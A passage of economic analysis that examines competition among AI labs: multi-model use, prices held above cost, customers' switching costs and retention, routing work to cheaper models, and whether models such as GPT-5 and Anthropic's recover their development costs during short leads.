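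Most firms concentrate on one model at a time. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. The researchers think these firms were mainly trying out the others. Azure offered few widely used models besides OpenAI's at the time, so the figures may understate how much firms would mix models from different companies.

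### Prices that stay above cost

In Bertrand's account, a rival's arrival forces the leader to cut its price. Closed labs seldom do this with a model already on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in only 1.8% of weeks, against 5.5% for open ones. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. Most closed models kept their launch price until they were withdrawn, and Anthropic charged the same $3 and $15 for every Sonnet model from 3.5 to 4.5. A lab typically lets the old model's price become uncompetitive and releases a better model at a similar price. For customers who switch, this resembles a price cut because they get more for the same money.

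Competition among hosts of the same open-weight model should come closest to the textbook case because every host runs identical weights, but their prices and service still differ. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* describes eighteen sellers quoting prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the same time. Demirer and colleagues found wide differences among hosts of the same model, with faster ones generally charging more. Some hosts produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest.

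Demirer and colleagues also measured how strongly those buyers react to price. They compared hosts of the same open model from day to day, controlling for fixed differences between hosts and daily changes in the model's popularity. A host that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens, which is a price elasticity of about 1.1. With identical products and attentive customers, the elasticity should be very large, because a slightly cheaper seller would take all the business.

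If the elasticity were really that low, a host's most profitable price would be about ten times its running cost, because that price is the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. Even with an elasticity of about 1.5, the top of the study's margin of error, the price would be nearly three times the cost. Hosts that compete on price almost certainly don't earn margins that large. More likely, customers take longer than a day to react, so a lasting price difference would move far more business than the estimate suggests. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly on price. The estimate covers only hosts of open models, so it is weak evidence of how customers would respond if a closed lab raised its prices.

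The elasticity of demand bears on the Jevons paradox, which Nadella invoked after DeepSeek's release. A price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity of the whole market is greater than one. When a single host cuts its price, part of its gain comes from other hosts, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower than the single-host figure of 1.1. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably do not increase total spending in the short run. Over several years, cheaper tokens may well increase it as companies find new uses for AI.

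The leading labs charge nearly the same prices as each other, but those prices are far above cost. GPT-6 Astra launched at the same $10 and $50 as Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost exactly as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Commodities would also be expected to have identical prices, but close to cost, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times the direct cost of serving its customers. Smolin's article takes the labs' flat price per token as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of profit, because in the theory a flat price equal to marginal cost produces the most value overall. That reasoning doesn't apply to a flat price several times higher than cost.

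Prices can stay above cost even when no lab is far ahead. The few sellers can see each other's price lists and may have learned that rivals will match a cut within weeks, so that cutting gains them little. Shortages of computing capacity would also keep prices up, as would customers' preferences for one lab's models over another's at equal scores. Each of these causes could weaken: new data centres may relieve the shortage, a lab with spare capacity may decide to undercut its rivals, and customers may find that the models have become more alike. The 85% gross margin of early 2026 is therefore a poor measure of what being ahead is worth, because some of it would have existed even if the best models had been equally good.

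## Do customers stay when a cheaper model catches up?

Businesses seldom stop paying a leading lab altogether, but they readily add its rivals and move work among the labs. A lab with a temporary lead can therefore gain a lasting customer without getting most of that customer's work. To keep the work, a lab needs customers to lose something by moving it elsewhere, which is one reason labs increasingly sell finished products as well as access to models.

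### What it takes to replace a model

Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant on one lab's model, and a rival now offers an equally good model for less. The easiest thing to change is the interface call, the line of code that sends each request to the model. On OpenRouter, a buyer replaces one string of text, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A company that calls a lab's service directly may have to change more code, but routing software can do most of the translation between the labs' interfaces.

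Prompts, the written instructions that go with each request, transfer less predictably because developers adjust them to suit one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best automatically tuned prompt for each of seven models and tried it unchanged on other models. Performance on chess puzzles improved in 31 of 49 pairings and got worse in 16. In a similar experiment on logical inference between sentences, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts taken from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. These effects are small, but a company can't know in advance how its own prompts will perform on a new model, so it has to test them. Testing is quick with a good set of test cases, which a company may have to write first but can reuse for every later model.

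If the assistant can also look up orders or issue refunds, developers must connect those tools to the new model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this still requires adapter code, because each lab has its own format for calling tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, reduces this work.

Security approval is slower and harder to automate. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), a company must review each new lab's security, interpret documentation that follows no standard format, and negotiate terms for how the lab stores and uses its data. But it does this only when it adds a lab, not when it moves work between labs it has already approved. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 100 large companies by the investment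 firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in which 81% were using or testing three or more model families. For those companies, the approval process protects established labs from newcomers much more than from one another.

Stored context can be the hardest thing to move to a new supplier. After a year, a company's assistant may hold conversation histories, document indexes and notes on how the company works. If the supplier keeps these in a form that only its own product can read, a customer who switches may have to start again. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sends the relevant parts with each request avoids most of the problem. Ordinary users rarely have that option. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had a record that he was "crazy about birds".

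Staff also learn which requests a particular model handles well, and some users grow attached to its style. Narayanan and Kapur recall in *Up the Stack* that OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested its removal.

Many of these costs are fixed, while the savings grow with use. The telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models. It wants to reach 70% within a year, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. If the remaining work uses tokens at the same rate and an open model saves 50 cents per million tokens, moving another 30% of the work would save about $2.5 million a year. A small firm using 10 million tokens a day would save about $1,800 a year by moving everything, which would not pay for a week of an engineer's time.

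The labs' revenue comes mostly from heavy users. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates from the records of the payments company Ramp that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A large company has more applications to convert, which offsets part of what it would save by switching. Even so, switching costs probably deter heavy users less than they deter customers who contribute little to the labs' revenue.

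### Who profits from an invention that others can copy?

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to imitators. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as distribution and after-sales support. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance that EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric, which already sold and serviced X-ray machines in American hospitals, later introduced its own scanner, and EMI left the business within a decade.

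In this argument, an asset gives its owner more power when it is hard to get elsewhere. Owning delivery lorries gives a firm little power because an inventor can hire them from many others. A network of engineers who know how to service scanners takes years to build, so its owner can claim much of the profit.

AI models meet Teece's starting condition, since rivals reproduce their abilities within months. In coding, the complementary assets are the agent software that lets a model read files, run programs and check its work, and the programmers who already use it. The labs have built up both. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that spending on the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on everyone else's coding products rose 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This raised the labs' share of the market from under a quarter to about 70%. Independent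 companies own such assets too. The code editor Cursor is popular with programmers, which may help explain why Elon Musk was about to buy it for $60 billion in July 2026, according to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026).

An important asset in selling models to large companies is the cloud service that already holds their data and contracts. In 2025, Google's models made more headway in large companies than in smaller ones, which a16z (2025) attributed partly to the large companies' existing use of Google's cloud. Yet Menlo estimates that Google's share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% over the following year. Distribution through the cloud did not make up for whatever customers preferred about other labs' models. The cloud companies may also be losing their place as intermediaries. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable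 getting models directly from the labs, up from about 40% in March 2024.

In consumer apps, ChatGPT benefits from being the assistant most people try first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that only 8.6% of ChatGPT's users had come to it from another assistant, compared with 31% of Claude's. But the 170 active users who gave complete answers used 2.8 assistants on average, and fewer than one in five used only one.

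### How quickly customers move on OpenRouter

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), one of the first studies of demand for rival models, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Use of each of three major new models jumped after release and levelled off within a few weeks. Google had not been known for leading models, but that did little to hold back Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, like Gemini 2.0 Flash, took no obvious business from rivals. Demirer and colleagues later reported the same patterns of substitution.

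Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it cost more than twice as much per input token and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests several explanations, including quality that benchmarks don't measure, brand, and closer integration with coding tools. But it was early to draw conclusions, because the data end less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release and Google at first limited how many requests each developer could make.

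Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mixture of models. Two of them, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also made heavy use of Gemini and DeepSeek. Such apps let users choose the model, so the mixture could come from many people who each stick to one. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), with data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in a month. That fits the concentration Demirer and colleagues saw among firms on Azure.

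Customers who use one model at a time may still switch to another. Zhang and colleagues tracked 62 frontier model versions on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took roughly four fifths of the lost share, or two thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Most of the loss occurred within applications that kept operating, so the same customers were changing models.

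How quickly a frontier version lost share depended on the type of work. It lost half its share of programming in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation did not decline. Role-play users may want a character to stay the same, and translation customers may have little to gain from a cleverer model. Sales didn't necessarily fall when share did. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median frontier version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before.

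Some evidence suggests that the first model to do a job well keeps its early users longer. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and a16z, call this the glass slipper effect. In their account, a new model doesn't fit most jobs, but customers whose jobs it does fit build their systems around it and stay.

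The retention is real, but the explanation for it is a guess, because the researchers could not see what users asked the models to do and singled out these groups after looking at the results. They also counted anyone who returned during the month as retained, even if that person now used the model for very little of their work. Even in these unusually loyal groups, 60% of users had left.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so these studies probably overstate how quickly other customers switch. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with carefully tested systems to switch more slowly. The ease of switching on OpenRouter also weakens an argument in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which treats the high price of closed models there as evidence of switching costs.

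### What business payments show

Surveys of companies show much less movement. In mid-2025, only 11% of teams surveyed by Menlo had changed supplier in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers still used older models because those models "work well enough", and concluded that switching costs were rising. But customers who would gain little from a better model may stay even if switching is free.

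Ramp's index tracks actual payments by more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment to a lab during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out many large enterprises (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that about 4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers cancelled each month in early 2026. If that rate held, about 61% would still be paying after a year. Anthropic was growing mainly as an addition to OpenAI, since 79% of its customers paid both. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI that April, and by October 44.8% of the businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

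Costa takes rare switching and growing lists of suppliers as evidence that the labs' models differ in lasting ways and complement one another. That may be partly right, but a company with accounts at three labs can also move work between them easily. Some have prepared to do so. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, to avoid being "beholden to any one model provider".

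Cancellation rates miss this kind of movement, because a business that shifts 90% of its work to a rival still counts as a customer. Retention also does less to protect a lab's market share when the market is growing quickly. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. A lab that began with 40% of that spending and kept every dollar, but won none of the growth, would have ended the year with about 7%.

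Estimates of which lab gained most from the growth differ by publisher. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models at 40% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and OpenAI's at 27% and 31%. In its survey, a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56% in January 2026. The two firms sampled different companies and measured somewhat different things, but Costa points out that in the disagreement that remains, each firm's figures favour the lab it invested in.

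### Sending only the hard tasks to the best model

Customers can also keep an expensive supplier and use it less. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, runs routine work on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and lets it call Claude Fable 5 when a task is too hard, as 锦缎 describes. Suppose GLM-5.2 costs 50 cents a task, Fable 5 costs $3, and one task in five needs Fable 5. A hundred tasks then cost $50 for GLM-5.2's first attempts and $60 for Fable 5 to do the hard ones. The total is $110, compared with $300 if Fable 5 did everything. Anthropic keeps the customer, but its revenue from this work falls 80%, from $300 to $60.

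Cursor reported a larger saving. It spent just over $10,000 building a web browser from scratch with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and its own model, Composer. Cursor has an interest in making Composer look good, so this is an example of what routing can save, not a typical result. Tinder's projected annual spending on AI rose from $1 million to $10 million between January and July 2026. Its technology chief considers frontier models already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks, and the company has begun sending some users' requests to open-weight models.

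Such arrangements were still uncommon in mid-2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms hosting many models, its rough measure of open-weight use. Of those, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Businesses on these platforms were heavy users, with median AI spending of $248 per employee in June, 23 times the figure for the typical business. One would expect this if the cost of setting up a second model is largely fixed. Menlo's survey puts open models at 19% of business usage and 4% of spending.

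More businesses seem to have economised by choosing a cheaper model from the same lab. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) describes companies making mid-range models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet, the default for their staff. The share of tokens going to the labs' most capable models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% a few weeks later. When a business switches this way, the lab keeps the customer and the work but loses the frontier premium. The top models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

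### Moving from models to products

Narayanan and Kapur accept that Bertrand competition will push the price of model access towards cost once computing is no longer scarce. They compare the labs with the builders of railways, telecoms networks and airlines, who seldom kept much of the value they created. Business software companies have done far better, with gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because customers find it hard to switch.

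They therefore expect the labs to move "up the stack", from models to the products and services built with them. ChatGPT and Claude Code are early steps. Software that holds a company's knowledge is further up, and "digital workers", such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are at the top. An agent that has worked with every team in a company would know a great deal about how the company operates. Unless the customer could transfer that knowledge to a rival's agent, replacing it would be like dismissing an employee everyone depends on.

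The essay describes several other reasons customers might stay. Labs can offer discounts for long commitments, and a customer's staff may forget how to do a task without AI. Buyers of writing or advice often can't judge its quality even after they receive it, so they stay with a name they trust.

Spending has moved in the direction the essay predicts, most clearly in coding, but high sales do not mean that customers are locked in. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks more cheaply when Anthropic took the lead, and that the cost of switching was "minimal". Coding agents are the labs' most successful product and also one of the easiest to replace, because they work on files that stay in the customer's own code repository. A programmer can close one agent and open the same project in another.

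Open standards make other products easier to replace too. If a company connects its databases through MCP, it can reuse much of that work with a rival's model. Narayanan and Kapur concede that profits may go elsewhere if standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and replaceable. They also expect large customers to demand portability before signing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* is less optimistic for customers, because suppliers still control logins and parts of the user interface, and exporting stored memory can be expensive even when the connections are standard.

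AI agents could also do much of the migration. Rewriting prompts, writing adapters and comparing test results are well-defined programming jobs, which agents already do well, and the chess study used software to tune its prompts automatically. If programming and testing account for $70,000 of a $100,000 migration, agents that cut that part by 80% would reduce the total to $44,000. There is little direct evidence of how much migration work agents do in practice. Agents can't grant security approval, cancel a three-year contract or recover data that a supplier won't release, so a lab that wants to keep its customers has good reason to concentrate on these obstacles.

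Selling finished products also puts the labs in competition with their own customers. Cursor buys models from Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a direct rival. At a gross margin of 85%, computing that costs the lab $1 sells for $6.67. The lab could therefore sell a finished product built on that computing for $5 and still make money, while a customer paying $6.67 for the same computing would lose money at that price. But this competition gives independent companies a strong reason to find another supplier or, like Cursor, to train their own model. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that SmartBear, a software company, was testing open-weight models in August 2026 partly to avoid depending on a lab that might launch a competing product.

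The labs also face established software companies that already have what Teece's theory says the labs need. Much of the data that could tie a customer to an AI product sits in systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, and Microsoft can add an assistant to software that businesses already pay for. In the a16z survey, 65% of large companies preferred to buy from an established supplier when they could. So far, the labs have done best in markets that customers can leave easily, such as coding, and are weakest where lock-in is strongest. By Menlo's count, newer AI companies, including the labs, have 96% of the market for AI coding products, but established companies have 91% in IT and 68% in human resources.

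## Can a lead of a few months pay for the model that created it?

A lead of a few months can pay for a model if enough customers use it in that time and it is cheap enough to run. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably fell short. In its four months as the company's main model, OpenAI earned less than half of what it had spent on research in the four months before the release. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are much stronger, and on a similar basis they suggest its recent models repaid half a year's research spending in about three months. Neither company publishes results for individual models, and both estimates depend heavily on which research one counts.

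### Lead time in older industries

Companies in other industries also rely on a head start. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research executives at American companies, across 130 lines of business, how well different methods protected the advantage gained from an innovation. The executives rated each method for their industry from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, lead time averaged 5.4, slightly behind sales and service efforts at 5.6. Patents used to prevent copying averaged 4.3, and secrecy averaged 3.6. For new production processes, lead time ranked first at 5.1, while patents averaged 3.5.

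Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, put a more concrete question to 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Their 1994 survey asked for what share of recent innovations each method had been effective. The average answers were:

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Own manufacturing capacity | 46% | 43% |
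| Own sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Respondents in both surveys rated lead time well above patents. Their answers also fit the behaviour of closed labs, which release models quickly and keep their training methods secret.

But the surveys are only limited evidence that an AI lab can recover its costs from a short lead. A rival that must build a factory to copy a product will usually need longer than the few months that labs now get. The answers are also managers' opinions about which methods helped, and a method can help a great deal without covering the cost of the research.

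### Amodei's model-by-model argument

Dario Amodei argues that the labs' annual losses are misleading because each model can be profitable even while its maker loses money. He made the case on the podcast Cheeky Pint, when Anthropic's revenue was about $5 billion a year. The blog post *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his starting point, a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. Suppose each later model costs ten times as much as the last and also brings in twice its cost the following year.

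| Year | Training the next model | Revenue from the last model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | none | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $200 million | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

Each of the two models released so far has brought in twice what it cost, yet the company loses ten times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If the third model brings in $20 billion in 2026 and the company spends only another $10 billion on training, it makes a $10 billion profit.

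The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million, just enough to cover its training. At 30%, it leaves $60 million, and the model loses money.

The argument also depends on the newest model, which has no sales yet. By the end of 2025 the company in the example has spent $11.1 billion, 90% of it on the third model. If that model brings in $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the company is down $3.9 billion overall before serving costs, even though its first two models succeeded. The company also can't safely stop spending, because, as *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out, open-weight models will catch up with any lab that stops releasing better models.

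### The break-even condition

How long a lead has to last depends on how much the model earns and when. A model repays its cost if

g × L + A ≥ D

where g is the monthly gross profit while the model is ahead, L is the number of months it stays ahead, A is everything it earns after a rival has matched it, and D is the cost of developing it. The lead it needs is therefore (D − A) / g.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month in gross profit while it leads. A rival matches it after four months, and competition then cuts the first model's gross profit to $250 million a month. If the model is on sale for a year in total, it earns $8 billion during the lead and $2 billion afterwards, and breaks even. If the rival arrives one month sooner, the model loses $1.75 billion. If customers are slow to leave and the model earns $500 million a month once matched, it needs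 a lead of two and two-thirds months to break even.

A lab with high margins or loyal customers can therefore recover the cost of a model during a short lead, but even eight months can be too short for a lab with neither.

### GPT-5's four months

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) is the most careful public attempt to apply this kind of test to a real model. It estimates what GPT-5 earned between its release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so the estimate covers everything the company sold in those four months, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. It draws on press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff.

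They put revenue at $6 billion and the cost of inference at $4 billion, including the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. (Epoch raised its estimate of inference costs in March 2026, so quotations from the January version show a higher margin.) Staff who ran the models cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative costs $0.2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research.

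The researchers estimated the cost of development as OpenAI's spending on research and development in the four months between the release of o3 in April and the release of GPT-5. This was about $5 billion, two and a half times the gross profit.

At $500 million a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn $5 billion. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 in a little over three months, and even open-weight models had nearly matched GPT-5 after about eight.

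The ten-month figure moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cost to recover | Gross profit per month | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's central estimates | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 10 |
| Gross margin at the low end of Epoch's range (25%) | $5 billion | $0.38 billion | 13 |
| Gross margin at the high end (45%) | $5 billion | $0.68 billion | 7 |
| Revenue keeps growing at 11% a month | $5 billion | $0.4 billion, rising | 8 |
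| Microsoft's share of revenue deducted | $5 billion | $0.2 billion | 25 |
| Only a final training run of $500 million counted | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 1 |

The 11% is the monthly growth rate of OpenAI's revenue between July and December 2025, when it rose from about $1 billion to $1.7 billion a month. OpenAI also reportedly passes about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft under an agreement between the two companies. Sevilla and colleagues leave this share out because it mainly affects how the companies divide the profit. That is sensible if the question is whether the model was worth making, though OpenAI's shareholders might count the share as a cost.

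The answer depends mostly on which research is counted. Grogan's estimate of $500 million for training GPT-4.5 is a reasonable guide to the cost of a single large run in 2025, and on that basis GPT-5 paid for itself in a month. But to get a successful run, a lab must also pay for researchers and failed experiments, so $5 billion is much closer to the true cost. Even that may be too low, since GPT-5 built on earlier reasoning models that OpenAI had also paid for.

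Earnings after December could have filled part of the gap. If GPT-5's gross profit had halved every three months once it was no longer the flagship, it would have earned about another $2.2 billion over the rest of its life. That would have brought the total to $4.2 billion, still short of $5 billion. With the same decline afterwards, a lead of just under six months would have been enough.

Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 bundle was "decidedly unprofitable" over its life. That seems right by their definition of the bundle, and it contradicts the claim by Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that models already repay their costs. But the finding covers one model from one company, at a time when 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending went to users who paid nothing. If free use is counted as marketing instead of a cost of serving customers, the gross margin rises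 to about 60%, and the spending on free users goes towards attracting subscribers who may pay for later models.

### Research that also serves later models

A lab keeps its research when it retires a model. OpenAI probably reused much of its work on GPT-5 in GPT-6, including data, software and knowledge of what had failed. Sevilla and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a lab raise money for the next one.

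The reply is fair, but if some of GPT-5's cost counts toward later models, some of the cost of earlier models must count toward GPT-5. Suppose half the value of each model's research goes to the next model. If OpenAI spends the same amount on every generation, we subtract $2.5 billion from GPT-5's cost and add $2.5 billion from the previous model, so the total is still $5 billion. If spending doubles with each generation, we add only $1.25 billion. GPT-5's cost is then $3.75 billion, and the lead needed to pay for it falls from ten months to seven and a half.

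Sharing research therefore improves the result only while research budgets are growing, and in this example it still leaves GPT-5 far short of paying for itself after four months. Sharing helps more if the knowledge lasts for many model generations. But as earlier sections described, rivals acquire much of the same knowledge within a year or so, and a lab gains little advantage from research that its rivals have also done.

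### How growth can hide a profit

The strongest defence of the labs' losses is that they come from growth. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, illustrates this with a chain of coffee shops. Each shop pays $6,000 a month in rent and makes $2 on every cup. It sells 250 cups in its first month and 250 more each month after that, so it breaks even in its twelfth month. The owner opens two more shops in month 13 and another four in month 25. The chain loses $5,500 in its first month, $10,500 in month 13 and $14,500 in month 25. An analyst who looked only at these totals would think the business was failing, even though every shop is on course to make money.

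A coffee shop, however, stays useful for years. By Lee's numbers, a shop needs 23 months to recover its early losses. If a rival opened next door after 12 months and took all its customers, the shop would have lost $33,000, and opening more shops would multiply the loss. The comparison supports the labs only if their models, or the customers those models bring in, last long enough for the labs to recover their early losses.

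Lee considers a loss-making company healthy if it makes a gross profit on what it sells. MoviePass failed this test because it sold cinema subscriptions for less than it paid for the tickets, so growth couldn't have saved it. OpenAI passed with GPT-5, though its margin was modest. The test is weaker for an AI lab than for a coffee chain, because the chain's rent stays fixed while the lab's cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

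The same effect appears in how a lab divides its computing. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on serving customers at a gross margin of 50%. It takes in $2 billion and has $1 billion left, which pays for as much computing for research as its customers use. If it isn't growing, it can continue like this indefinitely. Now suppose it expects its customers to use three times as much computing next year, and wants to use that much for research this year. It has to spend $3 billion on research and loses $2 billion, even though its prices, customers and margin haven't changed.

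In general, a lab with gross margin m can spend up to m / (1 − m) times its serving costs on research without losing money. The multiple is one half at a margin of 33%, one at 50%, three at 75% and 5.7 at 85%. The lab in the example would break even while tripling if its margin were 75%. These figures ignore marketing and administration, but they show why a lab needs a high margin to finance rapid growth without investors.

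The growth defence is weakest when a lab stops growing its research budget. If every lab slowed down together, they could keep selling their existing models for more than they cost to run, and none would need to spend as much on the next one. This is a good reason to doubt that AI services would disappear if investment stopped. But if one lab slows down alone, its rivals overtake it and its gross profit shrinks.

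Even a general slowdown might be less profitable than it looks, because it would give open-weight developers time to close the remaining gap. The industry would survive, but the labs might never earn the profits that would supposedly appear once growth slowed.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Outsiders had to judge these arguments from leaks and estimates until October 2026, when Anthropic published accounts in its prospectus. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and Tully puts its adjusted operating income at $1.62 billion.

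The same accounts report a net loss of about $80 billion for the half, but this figure has no bearing on whether Anthropic's models make money. Nearly all of the loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises, the shares it will have to hand over are worth more, and it must record the increase as a loss. If a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion, and its share price triples, it records a loss of $2 billion without paying out any cash. The loss falls on existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

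The cash flow figures are clearer. Tully reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion over the half and that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods, leaving about $3.45 billion.

A week after the first filing, Anthropic added its third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the exact figures, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the adjusted margins. Together with the half-year totals, they make it possible to work out most of the year quarter by quarter:

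| Anthropic, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | about 9.9 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter computing figure follows from Sacra's report that Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing.

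The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The adjusted figures look better because they leave out share-based pay and, in the third quarter, $2.0 billion of charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Leaving out the donation charges is reasonable, since they have nothing to do with making or selling models. Leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify, because the company would have to replace it with cash if staff stopped accepting shares, and researchers are one of the main costs of developing a model. Adding back only the donation charges turns the third-quarter loss of $567 million into a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

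Anthropic blames its lower margin on short-term computing capacity, which cost $5.0 billion, about half of its computing spending in the quarter. The company says such capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion by ordering earlier. It has since raised its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, to $895.4 billion.

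Competition had a smaller but visible effect. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so it would have risen by about $6 billion without the reductions if use had stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if a lab has to give up part of its premium to keep customers, but its market is growing much faster than its prices are falling.

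### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the latest figures come from investor documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. According to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 the quarter before. The losses exclude share-based pay, and including the third quarter's $2.6 billion would raise that quarter's loss to about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

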